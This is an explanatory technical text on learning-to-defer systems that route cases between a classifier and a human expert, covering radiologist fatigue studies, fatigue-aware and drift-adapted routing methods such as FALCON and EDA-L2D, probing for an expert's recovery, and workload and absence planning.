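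Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues at University Hospital Basel studied fatigue in routine work. They compared 117,402 draft reports by radiology residents (doctors in training) with the final versions that senior radiologists had corrected. According to RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*, drafts from the end of a shift were 16% less similar to the final text than drafts from eight in the morning. Similarity was lowest on Fridays and rose for a while after lunch. The measure counts changed words, so it can't distinguish the correction of a missed fracture from the rewording of a clumsy sentence.

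Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, review experiments that measured diagnosis. In one, 40 readers looked for bone fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of clinical work, and their ranking score fell from 0.885 to 0.852. In another, 12 radiologists scored 0.926 by day and 0.806 after an overnight shift. Experience may protect against this decline. When 44 readers searched chest scans for nodules, the residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% over the day, but the senior radiologists' didn't fall. Errors also rose in records from practice. Among ten residents working more than ten hours at a stretch, serious discrepancies rose from 1% of images to 2% in the last two hours.

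### The vigilance decrement and the screening trial

Those studies concern whole working days, while other research looks at a single sitting. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection during long, repetitive monitoring the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, while urging people to pay attention did nothing.

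*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces a long dispute over what declines during a long watch. Observers may become less able to tell targets from non-targets, or they may demand more evidence before reporting one. Reviews in the 1970s mostly favoured the second explanation. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of ability in the great majority of them, but later researchers have challenged that finding. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and says its cause is still an open question.

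In breast screening in England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 to 40 women. If vigilance fades within a batch and both readers go through it in the same order, both are least alert for the same women. If one of them reverses the order, a fresher reader should see each woman, and the pair should find more cancers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a randomised trial with 360 readers, 46 screening centres and 1,194,147 women.

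Reversing the order made almost no difference to detection. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.04. Some readers departed from the planned order, which affected 13% of women in the reversed group, but a more direct check also found that individual readers were as likely to find a cancer on the 40th case as on the first. However, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case.

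A batch of 40 takes less than half an hour to read, perhaps too short for a decline to show. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined up batches that the same reader had read without a 20-minute break between them, and followed readers for up to 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening, to include those the readers had missed. The share of cancers found didn't change. Recalls fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Recalls fell over the session whichever direction the reader went through the batch, so differences between the women can't explain the fall.

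In the Norwegian programme, radiologists found slightly fewer cancers late in a long sitting. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and the 150th case in a sitting, the share of cancers found fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, and the share of healthy women cleared rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Per 1,000 readings, that is about 0.3 fewer cancers found and 11 fewer false alarms.

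Both countries' results are consistent with readers needing more evidence to flag cancer later in a sitting. For a deferral system, whether this shift counts as a decline depends on the share of cases with cancer. If all errors are weighted equally, the reader would appear about one percentage point more accurate by the 150th case on the Norwegian screening population. The same shift would lower accuracy by 0.8 points if half the cases had cancer, and would leave it unchanged if about 29% did.

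The English results are a good reason not to build a laboratory fatigue curve into a routing rule without checking it. They don't show that an expert on a deferral queue will hold up equally well, because deferral changes the conditions of the work. Screening readers set their own pace and choose their own breaks. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled their own timing, little decline appeared at a low or medium load, but one developed when the load was high. Screening readers also see mostly normal images. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that an AI that removes the easy normal cases would leave harder work, which may tire radiologists more, and a higher share of disease, which should make them better at finding it. Nor did the trial concern the end of a ten-hour shift, where the residents' errors doubled. (Loss of attention because a person trusts the machine is a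 separate matter.)

### Routing with a running count of the expert's cases

FALCON, the method of Zhang and colleagues, assumes that an expert does tire and plans the routing around it. It starts with a curve for the expert's accuracy $w$ after answering $\rho$ cases in a session of $L$ cases:

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho\le\hat\rho L\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \text{if } \rho>\hat\rho L\end{cases}$$

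The first line describes a warm-up, in which accuracy climbs from $w_0$ to a peak. The second describes an S-shaped decline towards a floor, $w_{\text{base}}$. The peak and the midpoint of the decline occur at fractions $\hat\rho$ and $\bar\rho$ of the session, and $k$ sets how steep the decline is. One example expert starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%, with the peak at 5% of the session and the midpoint at 37.5%. In a session of 200 cases, this expert is 100% accurate at the 10th case, 85% at the 75th and 72% at the 100th.

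A simulated session then runs as follows:

1. A case arrives. The routing policy, a neural network, receives the case and the current count $\rho$.
2. The policy gives the case to the classifier or to the expert.
3. If the expert answers, the answer is right with probability $w(\rho)$, and the count goes up by one. If the classifier answers, the count stays where it is.
4. The system earns one point if the final answer is right.

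In ordinary learning to defer, the ideal rule can consider each input separately. The count makes this problem different, because every case routed to the expert makes the expert slightly worse on all later ones. A problem in which each action changes the state that later actions start from is a Markov decision process. FALCON's is a constrained one because it also limits the expert's workload.

Planning ahead can increase the number of correct answers, as a variation on the worked example shows. Suppose the expert gets 85% of the first 100 routed cases right, 76% of the next 50 and 64% of the last 50, whichever cases they are. Suppose too that the classifier gets 75% of the day's first 150 unclear cases right but only 55% of the last 50, which still averages 70%. A rule that compares the two accuracies case by case routes all 200 cases to the expert, who is more accurate each time (85% against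 75%, 76% against 75% and 64% against 55%) and gets 155 right. A rule that plans ahead leaves the middle 50 to the classifier. This loses half a correct answer on those cases, but the expert then gets 76% of the last 50 right instead of 64%, a gain of six. The total rises to 160.5 correct answers.

FALCON learns such trade-offs by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It uses proximal policy optimisation, a training method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Let $J_r$ be the expected number of points and $J_c$ the expected share of cases that go to the expert. The team sets a lower limit $d_l$ and an upper limit $d_u$ on that share, and training maximises

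$$J_r-\lambda_u\max(0,\,J_c-d_u)-\lambda_l\max(0,\,d_l-J_c).$$

The multipliers $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_l$ act as prices. After each round of sessions, training adjusts them, the upper one by

$$\lambda_u\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_u+\alpha(J_c-d_u)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. While the policy sends the expert too many cases, $\lambda_u$ keeps rising and routing costs more, until the share drops below the limit and the price comes down again. The lower multiplier does the same for a policy that routes too little. To get a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%.

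These limits apply to an average over sessions, so a particular day can exceed them. A contract that caps an expert's daily cases would also need a hard stop. The multipliers hold the workload at a level someone has chosen, so a team that wants the best workload has to train at several settings and compare. The policy uses only the count, unlike methods that infer drift from the expert's record of right and wrong answers.

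### What the benchmark rewards

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, FA-L2D, from four image collections: everyday objects in 100 classes, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. Each session has 100 or 200 images and a simulated expert whose curve they draw at random from set ranges. They scored each method by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve, as Nguyen and colleagues did. FALCON scored 74.01 on the everyday objects, compared with 71.01 for the best of four existing methods. It led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three collections.

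They then fixed three kinds of expert for the everyday objects. The first expert's performance stays above 80% throughout, the second's peaks after about 40 cases and gradually declines, and the third's falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. They tested each method twice with each expert, once after training it on that expert's performance curve and once without that training.

| Simulated expert | FALCON, trained on the curve | Best other method | FALCON, not trained on it | Best other method |
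|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 79.58 | 78.78 | 79.70 | 77.25 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.93 | 73.10 | 76.20 | 71.56 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.36 | 67.36 | 71.68 | 67.49 |

FALCON performs almost as well on a fatigue curve that is new to it, which matters because no team will know its expert's curve exactly. The other methods fall further behind FALCON when the expert tires. Giving one of them the same memory layers as FALCON, but not the sequential training, improved its results at high coverage and worsened them at low coverage. So the planning learned through sequential training seems to contribute something that memory alone doesn't.

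With the nearly constant expert, however, no method of combining the classifier and the expert beat the better of the two working alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that deferral is valuable when people tire. Another possible explanation is that their simulated expert is equally likely to be wrong on every image at a given moment. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer then reduces to selective prediction, which can exploit only the classifier's confidence. In the worked example, deferral beats the expert alone by 16 cases a day even though the expert never tires, because the expert's accuracy differs between clear and unclear cases.

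The same feature makes deferral look better than it is in the other two settings. The classifier is right on 65% of the everyday objects. An expert whose accuracy drops below 50% after 80 cases does badly when answering all 200, so giving that expert the first few dozen images and the classifier the rest would beat either one alone, regardless of what the images show.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are simulated, that individuals may tire in other ways, and that every case adds the same amount of fatigue. In practice, the cases routed to an expert are the hard ones, which probably tire people faster. Their model also allows no recovery within a session, so an expert who answers 100 cases in two hours ends up as tired as one who spreads them over a working day. But breaks helped Mackworth's observers, and the Basel residents' reports improved after lunch. The simulated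 decline is also steep. On the colon images, it reaches its midpoint after 25 to 50 answers, whereas the English screening readers found as many cancers at the 200th woman as at the start.

FALCON beat the other methods on the one test that Zhang and colleagues describe as real-world, which uses a curve from mammogram reading in which the share of cancers found falls from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The curve comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), which used a British self-assessment scheme and found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. *The time course of cancer detection performance*, which Gale later co-wrote, describes that result as consistent with a rising threshold, meaning that readers found fewer cancers but correctly cleared more cases without cancer. The test uses only the fall in cancers found and applies it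 as a loss of overall accuracy on images of colon tissue with four possible answers, a task on which no radiologist's fatigue was measured. It shows that FALCON can handle a curve of that shape, but not whether an expert on a routed queue would follow it.

### A stopping point for the worked example

In the planning example, the expert's accuracy falls from 85% to 76% and then to 64%. If the classifier is right on 70% of unclear cases all day, the expert should stop when their accuracy drops below 70%.

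| Unclear cases routed | Coverage | System right, if the expert tires | System right, if the expert stays at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 931 | 946 |
| 150 | 85% | 934 | 938.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 931 | 931 |
| 0 | 100% | 916 | 916 |

If the tiring expert answers all 200 deferred cases, they get 85 + 38 + 32 = 155 right, or 77.5%. The system then gets 776 + 155 = 931 right, only one more than the 930 expected from the expert working alone at their measured accuracy, though an expert who tires after 100 cases would be unlikely to maintain that accuracy over 1,000. If the expert stops after 150 cases and the model answers the other 50, the total is 776 + 123 + 35 = 934.

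Capping the workload gains three correct cases a day if the expert tires, but loses 7.5 if the expert doesn't. Judged on accuracy alone, the cap is worth imposing only if the team is at least 71% sure that the decline is real, and the team shouldn't be that sure on the basis of a curve borrowed from a laboratory or a simulation. A rest may work better than a cap. If a break after 100 cases brought the expert back to 85% accuracy for the second hundred, the system would get 946 cases right, twelve more than with the cap.

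The team can measure the decline on its own queue by recording each answer's position in the day. The test batch described earlier can't show the decline because it is spread over several days to keep fatigue out. At 50 answers a day in each block, estimating accuracy to within five points takes about 280 answers, or six days, for the middle block and about 350, or just over seven days, for the last. That margin is just narrow enough to show that 76% is above the classifier's 70% and 64% is below it.

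The team should put each day's cases in random order, or reverse the order on randomly chosen days, much as the English trial did with randomly chosen batches. Otherwise the expert may seem to do worse late in the day only because harder cases arrive then. In the Norwegian data, the cancer detection rate was nearly twice as high in the first three cases of a sitting as in those after the 66th, probably because colleagues had sometimes pointed out suspicious images to be read first. The team can check whether the expert's threshold has moved by counting misses and false alarms separately for each block, as with the test batch. If it has, the team can use the penalties in the loss to decide whether the late cases should go back to the classifier.

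## Tracking an expert whose accuracy changes over time

A cap or a break can deal with a decline that follows the same course every day. Other changes in an expert's accuracy are harder to schedule around, such as when a moderator gets better at applying a new policy over several weeks or a radiologist has a bad month after a run of night shifts. Any change in an expert's accuracy over time is called expert drift. A deferral rule can allow for drift by learning a pattern in advance or by using the expert's recent results. So far, the evidence is better for learning a pattern in advance.

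### The ideal rule with a time index

Let $t$ be a case's position in the sequence the expert works through, such as the 30th case of the day. The ideal rule now defers input $x$ at time $t$ exactly when

$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

Only the left side of the rule, the expert's accuracy, depends on time. The chance that a given scan shows a tumour doesn't depend on the time of day, so the best classifier stays the same. The deferral rule becomes a function $r(x,t)$, which can send a scan to the expert in the morning and keep an identical one in the afternoon. The argument for the rule is the same as before, applied to each pair of input and time. It assumes that sending a case to the expert doesn't make them less accurate on later ones, an effect that FALCON handles with its running count. Mou and colleagues also assume that the task doesn't change. In fraud detection,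 criminals adapt, so the right side of the rule changes too and the classifier needs retraining.

Drift in the expert's accuracy changes the routing only if it changes whether the expert or the classifier is more accurate on a given type of case. In the worked example, a fall in the expert's accuracy on unclear cases from 85% to 75% leaves the routing unchanged, because the classifier is right on only 70% of them. If the expert falls to 65%, a fixed rule that still sends unclear cases to the expert gets 776 + 130 = 906 cases right, while a rule that adjusts to the drift gives them to the classifier and gets 916 right. On clear cases, drift doesn't affect the routing unless the expert improves from 95% to at least the classifier's 97%.

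The surrogate loss also works when the expert's accuracy changes. Write $\alpha_t$ for the expert's chance of being right at time $t$ and $\eta_k$ for the probability of class $k$. Minimizing the loss gives "defer" a score of $\alpha_t/(1+\alpha_t)$ and class $k$ a score of $\eta_k/(1+\alpha_t)$. The denominators are the same, so the option most likely to be right always scores highest. For an unclear case with the expert at 85%, "defer" scores 0.46 and the most likely class scores 0.38. With the expert at 65%, the scores are 0.39 and 0.42, so the classifier makes the prediction.

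### One deferral output per step, or a network with a memory

Mou and colleagues built two versions of this rule, which they call EDA-L2D (Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer). The first has one classifier and a separate deferral output for each time step, so a session of 50 cases has 50 deferral outputs. It learns, for example, that the expert tends to be less accurate around the 40th case, but it receives no information about how the expert is performing in the current session.

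The second uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases. At each step, it receives the new case and a record of whether the expert's last answer was right. In training, that record is complete. In use, it covers only the cases the system deferred, so between deferrals the network keeps the last result it received.

They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 images, with drift taken from real people. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 of the test images in sequence. Only 18 lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves, and nine of those 18 failed the attention checks. Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 and turned each one's record into a 50-step accuracy curve. At each step, the simulated expert was right with the probability given by the curve, regardless of the image.

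| System accuracy (%) | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's pattern | Nearly perfect for 120 images, then a sharp fall | Brief drop to about 15%, then recovery | Improves, then declines late |
| Fixed rule | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| One output per step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Fixed rule, real answers | 87.7 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| One output per step, real answers | 92.2 | 90.7 | 95.6 |
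| Recurrent network, real answers | 91.5 | 90.8 | 96.1 |

The last three rows come from replaying the workers' actual answers in their original order. The gains remained even though real people, unlike the simulated expert, find some images harder than others. With only 200 answers per worker, the estimates are rough, and the gain for worker 54 could be chance. The accuracy curves used in training also came from these same answers, so the replay doesn't show that a worker's next session would follow the same curve.

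The second experiment used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital labelled for 14 findings. The simulated expert's accuracy varied over the working week in the same pattern as in the Basel residents' reports. Mou and colleagues reported an average AUROC, a ranking score, across the findings of 0.792 with a fixed rule, 0.837 with one output per step and 0.836 with the recurrent network. With a second accuracy curve, based on emergency-department reports, the scores were 0.774, 0.807 and 0.806.

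However, they had to exaggerate the drift to get these results. They first scaled the curve to the range of accuracy found among individual CheXpert radiologists, from 69.5% to 88.5%. Drift within that range was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they amplified it until accuracy swung between 50% and 100%. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. Ordinary drift in a radiologist's accuracy may therefore be too small to justify a routing rule that tracks it.

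The third experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, in sequences of ten. Mou and colleagues invented three curves for the expert's accuracy that crossed the classifier's accuracy of about 88%, so that the better choice between expert and classifier would change during a sequence.

| System accuracy (%) | Steady fall from 100% to 55% | Warm-up, then fatigue | Improvement with practice, from 65% |
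|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 90.7 | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| One output per step | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Recurrent network | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.9 |

These gains of about 0.4 to 1.4 points show that the method works when the expert's accuracy drifts past the classifier's, but not how often this happens with moderators.

### Why recent results added so little

The recurrent network can use the time step and the expert's recent results. To separate their effects, Mou and colleagues withheld the expert's results from the network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, and the network still beat the fixed rule by 2.96, 2.11 and 0.87 points for the three workers. The expert's accuracy followed the curve the network had trained on, so the network could estimate it from the time step alone.

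They then made the expert's accuracy fall 5, 10 or 15 points below the curve for five images in a row. Feedback helped more in these tests because nothing else could reveal the change. With the 15-point drop, it was worth 0.58 points for worker 454, up from 0.37 without a drop, and 0.39 points for worker 1004, up from 0.03.

The recurrent network still didn't handle the unexpected drop in the expert's accuracy well. For worker 1004, its lead over the fixed rule shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74 during the deepest drop. The version with one output per step, which gets no feedback, matched or beat the recurrent network for all three workers at every depth of drop. It also did better in sessions extended to 60 images. For worker 54, the recurrent network fell 1.58 points below the fixed rule when the expert stayed ten points worse than expected over those extra images.

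A single answer is weak evidence, which probably explains much of this. Suppose a team thinks its expert's accuracy on unclear cases is equally likely to be 85% or 65%. One wrong answer raises the probability of 65% from 50% to 70%, and one right answer lowers it to 43%. A five-case lapse ends before enough evidence accumulates, particularly if the system deferred only some of the five cases. Late feedback helps even less. When the outcomes reached the network only every ten steps, the value of feedback for worker 454 fell from 0.36 points to 0.15. Reversing 30% of the outcomes at random reduced it only to 0.27.

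Time of day is therefore likely to predict changes in the expert's accuracy within a shift better than recent results do, if the pattern repeats. Recent results become useful for changes that last days or weeks.

### Learning only from the expert consulted

EDA-L2D needs a training set with the expert's answers at every time step. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* instead learns while in use. For each case, the system either picks a class itself or sends the case to one of the available experts. The only feedback it gets is whether that choice was right and what it cost, which researchers call bandit feedback.

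Its choices must therefore be partly random. With probability $\gamma_t=\min\{1/2,\,t^{-1/3}\}$ on case $t$, the algorithm picks at random among all classes and available experts, and it reweights the results as DeSalvo and colleagues do. At the 1,000th case, $\gamma_t$ is 10%. In a two-class task with one expert, a random pick is the wrong class a third of the time, so the algorithm would give a randomly chosen wrong answer in about 3% of cases, which no hospital would accept. Randomizing only whether to consult the expert, as with the random share of cases described earlier, is much safer.

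The guarantee concerns regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule chosen with hindsight. Over $T$ cases, expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, times a constant that depends on the number of classes and experts. Regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of cases grows eightfold. This requires that

- the relation between a case and its correct answer stays fixed, even if the mix of cases and the experts change,
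- the scores that decide the routing are linear functions of the input, and
- a single such rule comes as close to the ideal on the surrogate loss as one chosen afresh for every case.

Regret here compares the system with one fixed rule, so low regret means that the system follows drift only if the input contains something that reveals it, such as the date. A second bound improves the rate to $\sqrt{T}$ if a single option is almost certainly the best on every case. As the paper defines it, this condition can hold only if every available expert is nearly always wrong or very expensive to consult, so the faster rate doesn't cover situations where deferring is useful.

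In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with help from three simulated experts. Each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two, and the categories each one knew changed during the test. The experts the system consulted were mostly right, and its accuracy rose while these changes were happening. In a smaller test with human labels for CIFAR-10 images, the system also beat a rule based on confidence.

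### Inferring one expert's state from another's answer

If several experts drift together, an answer from one contains information about the rest. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, use this for forecasting. Their model represents the experts through hidden quantities that change over time. One is shared by all experts, each expert also has a private one, and a hidden regime, such as ordinary or unusual demand, determines how they change. When the system consults expert $k$ and sees a forecast $d_k$, it updates its expectation for another expert $\ell$:

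$$\mu_\ell^{+}=\mu_\ell+\frac{\sigma_{\ell k}}{\sigma_{kk}}\,(d_k-\mu_k).$$

Here $\mu$ is an expected forecast, $\sigma_{kk}$ is the variance of expert $k$'s forecast, and $\sigma_{\ell k}$ is the covariance between the forecasts of experts $\ell$ and $k$. The forecasts are measured relative to a reference prediction. Within a given regime, if the correlation between two experts' forecasts is 0.8, seeing one forecast reduces the variance of the other by 64%. The system can therefore revise its estimate of an expert it hasn't consulted for a long time.

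The regret bound also grows as $\sqrt{T}$, against a stronger comparison that may switch experts every round, and the method needs no random exploration. The guarantee requires one of the candidate models fitted to past data to be accurate. It also requires either that the past data rule out the inaccurate candidates or that outcomes in use reveal how the experts' costs differ. On three real time series, the method had a lower cost than eight bandit methods. Its lead was 9.6% on the Jena series and 1.2% to 1.7% on the other two.

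All of those experts were forecasting programs, and Montreuil and colleagues rely on three conditions that people often break. First, the archive records every available expert's forecast, so the problem of missing answers returns when the experts are people. Second, the true value arrives on every round, whichever expert was consulted, whereas no one ever finds out whether a declined payment was fraud. Third, consulting an expert doesn't change that expert's forecasts, while a person tires or learns with each case. The idea might still suit a team of analysts who all face the same new fraud scheme, since one analyst's sudden errors would be a reason to check the others, but it wouldn't help when one analyst gets worse for reasons the others don't share.

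### Adapting to a different person

The most abrupt change comes when a different expert takes over. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains one system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one. Like the system of Ramgolam and colleagues, it uses a small set of the new expert's past answers, called the context set. The ideal rule uses $P(m=y\mid x,E)$, the chance that expert $E$ is right on case $x$. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could provide the context set by reading a few historical cases before a shift.

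In the worked example, suppose the regular expert gets 85% of unclear cases right, a stand-in gets 65%, and each works half the days. A rule based on their average of 75% always defers these cases, and the system gets 906 cases right on the stand-in's days. A rule that adapts leaves the unclear cases to the model on those days, and the system gets 916 right.

Tailor and colleagues compared two ways of using the context sets, which had 50 answers for everyday images and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. One fine-tunes a model of the average expert. The other feeds the set into a network that can give more weight to past cases resembling the new one, and it worked better. The more the experts' strengths differed, the larger the gains over a rule for the average expert. Without a context set, the network left nearly 99% of cases to the classifier, which is cautious but works poorly if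 the classifier is weak.

Tailor and colleagues prove that minimising their surrogate loss gives the ideal rule for each expert. The proof assumes that new experts come from the same fixed population as those in training. All the experts in the tests were simulated, and the paper leaves experts who change after training to future work. A team could collect the context set again every few weeks and treat the same person as a new expert each time, though nobody in these studies tested that.

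*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) replaces the learned description of an expert with a simple statistical estimate of the expert's accuracy on each class. The estimate starts from a prior, which acts like a set of earlier answers. With a prior worth 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones, an expert who gets 6 out of 10 right has an estimated accuracy of (17 + 6) / 30, or 77%, instead of 60%. The prior keeps a few unlucky answers from distorting the estimate, but it also slows the response to a real decline. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 28% on experts who weren't in the training data.

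*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* finds that earlier methods can fail when the new expert is unlike anyone in training, because they learn shortcuts tied to particular classes. Its system instead uses the expert's estimated skill on the class the classifier ranks first. It did better than other methods on medical images and on a set of everyday images with real human labels, and it needed fewer labels. A per-class estimate can't tell a clear case from an unclear one of the same class, so a team like the one in the worked example would need to estimate the expert's skill on each kind separately.

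### The feedback trap

Any method that relies on the expert's recent results can miss a recovery in the expert's accuracy. Suppose the expert in the worked example falls to 65% on unclear cases, and the system correctly stops deferring them. A month later, the expert is back at 85%. The system now gets 916 cases right a day when it could get 946, but it can't detect the recovery because it no longer sends the expert any unclear cases. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers has this problem, and they suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

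Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose a rule stops deferring whenever the expert gets fewer than 14 of a block of 20 cases right, because 14 out of 20 matches the classifier's 70% accuracy. An expert who is still 85% accurate fails a given block about 2% of the time. With 200 routed cases a day, or ten blocks, the rule would wrongly stop deferring on about one day in five, and nothing would restart deferral. Judging the expert on a full day's 200 answers makes this mistake very unlikely.

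Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, describe a similar trap in a system that learns to correct an expert's answers. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert seems not worth consulting, and once the system stops consulting that expert, it gets no new data on how to correct their answers. They add an uncertainty bonus, which favours an expert who might still turn out to be good, and prove that regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$. But the proof assumes that the relation between the case and the expert's risk stays fixed. The system has little uncertainty about an expert with a long record and gives them a small bonus, so this method might also miss a recovery in their accuracy.

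The simplest way out of the trap is to keep sending the expert a few unclear cases, called probes. The number needed depends on the size of the change that the team wants to detect. To test whether an expert has risen from accuracy $p_0$ to $p_1$, it is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of declaring a recovery that hasn't happened, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that has. For 65% and 85%, the calculation is

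$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.477+0.84\times0.357}{0.20}\right)^2\approx 29.4,$$

or about 30 probes. If the team resumes deferral when the expert gets at least 24 of the 30 right, an expert still at 65% passes about 6% of the time and one who is back at 85% passes about 85% of the time.

| Change to detect | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 65% to 85% | 30 |
| 70% to 85% | 50 |
| 77% to 85% | 154 |

Thirty probes take three days at ten a day. If the expert is still at 65% and their answers are final, probing loses an average of half a correct answer a day, whereas missing a recovery loses 30 a day. Wrongly resuming deferral also does little harm, because the expert then answers 200 unclear cases a day and their low accuracy soon shows. The team needs the true answer for each probe, though, so if biopsy results take two weeks, it will learn about a recovery more than two weeks late.

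An expert who passes the test on ten cases a day may not be as accurate on 200. If the workload caused the decline, the expert may have recovered because the system took the work away, and sending it all back could start the decline again. Returning the cases in stages, perhaps 50 a day at first, would show whether the accuracy holds.

### Correctness records as a way to monitor workers

Every method that uses recent results needs a running record of when each expert was right or wrong. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use these records to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using them only to decide when to defer. They also want experts to be able to override the system. This is because the system takes over more cases when it rates an expert as unreliable, which reduces human oversight if the classifier is the one making mistakes.

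The records would also be a poor basis for judging staff. They come from the hard cases, so an expert with 85% on record may be as good as a colleague who scores 93% on a random sample. A sound expert would also fail the probe test about 15% of the time. That error rate is tolerable if failing only leads to another few days of probes, but it is too high to justify a disciplinary meeting.

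## Planning for an expert who is busy or absent

The ideal rule compares the model's accuracy with the expert's, one case at a time. It doesn't account for how many cases the expert already has waiting or whether the expert is at work.

### More cases than the expert can answer

In the worked example, the rule sends the expert about 200 cases a day. If each of the 1,000 cases has a 20% chance of being unclear, the daily number typically varies by about 13 either way. An expert who can answer 200 gets too many on about half of all days. If unfinished cases carry over, the backlog averages about 90 cases after 100 working days and keeps growing. An expert who can answer 225 is overloaded on only about one day in 45. Real arrivals come in bursts, though, and a flu outbreak might bring 350 unclear scans in one day. A minimum coverage doesn't prevent this, because it limits the expert's average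 share of cases, not the number on a given day.

Raising the penalty $c$ for consulting the expert also routes fewer cases to them, but it can damage the classifier if the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, as *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains. This happens because the surrogate losses that Charusaie and colleagues describe weight each option by the highest cost on that case minus the option's own cost. Suppose there are ten classes, $c$ is 0.1 and the expert's recorded answer is wrong. Deferring then costs 1.1, each wrong class costs 1 and the right class costs 0. The right class gets a weight of 1.1, but each of the nine wrong classes gets 0.1, or 0.9 together, so training partly rewards wrong answers. With no penalty, the wrong classes would get zero weight. To fix this, researchers have proposed either setting the deferral rule after training the classifier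 or removing the unwanted term from joint training.

A threshold can also give only coarse control over how many cases a system defers. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that small changes in the threshold sometimes made a system defer every image.

### When the classifier has to answer the deferred cases

Joint training can leave the classifier bad at the cases it defers, as Leitão and colleagues warned. The system loss ignores the classifier's errors on those cases, so a model with limited flexibility specialises in the cases it will keep.

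Suppose such a specialised classifier gets 55% of the unclear cases right and a general one gets 70%. On a day without the expert, that is 110 of the 200 for the specialised classifier and 140 for the general one. If both get 97% of the clear cases right, their totals are 886 and 916.

A team would accept this weakness only in return for better answers on the clear cases. Suppose the specialised classifier gets 98% of those right.

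| Correct answers a day | Expert present | Expert absent | Average, if the expert works five days in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 954 | 894 | 937 |
| General classifier | 946 | 916 | 937 |
| Specialised, with the general one as a fallback | 954 | 916 | 943 |

The specialised classifier is the better choice only if the expert is absent on fewer than about 27% of days. If cases arrive every day, an expert who takes weekends off is already absent on about 29% of them. The option in the last row combines the advantages, but the team must test and maintain two models.

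The alternative is staged training, which *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* calls two-stage. It gives up the accuracy that specialisation would have added. Charusaie and colleagues bound this loss using the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. If the classifier's family has dimension $d$, some combination of data and expert makes staged training lose at least $1/(d+1)$ in accuracy. That is ten percentage points for $d=9$ and one point for $d=99$. These are worst cases, but in their CIFAR-10 experiment the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier got larger. For a team with a large model, a fallback that works on every case is probably worth the small loss.

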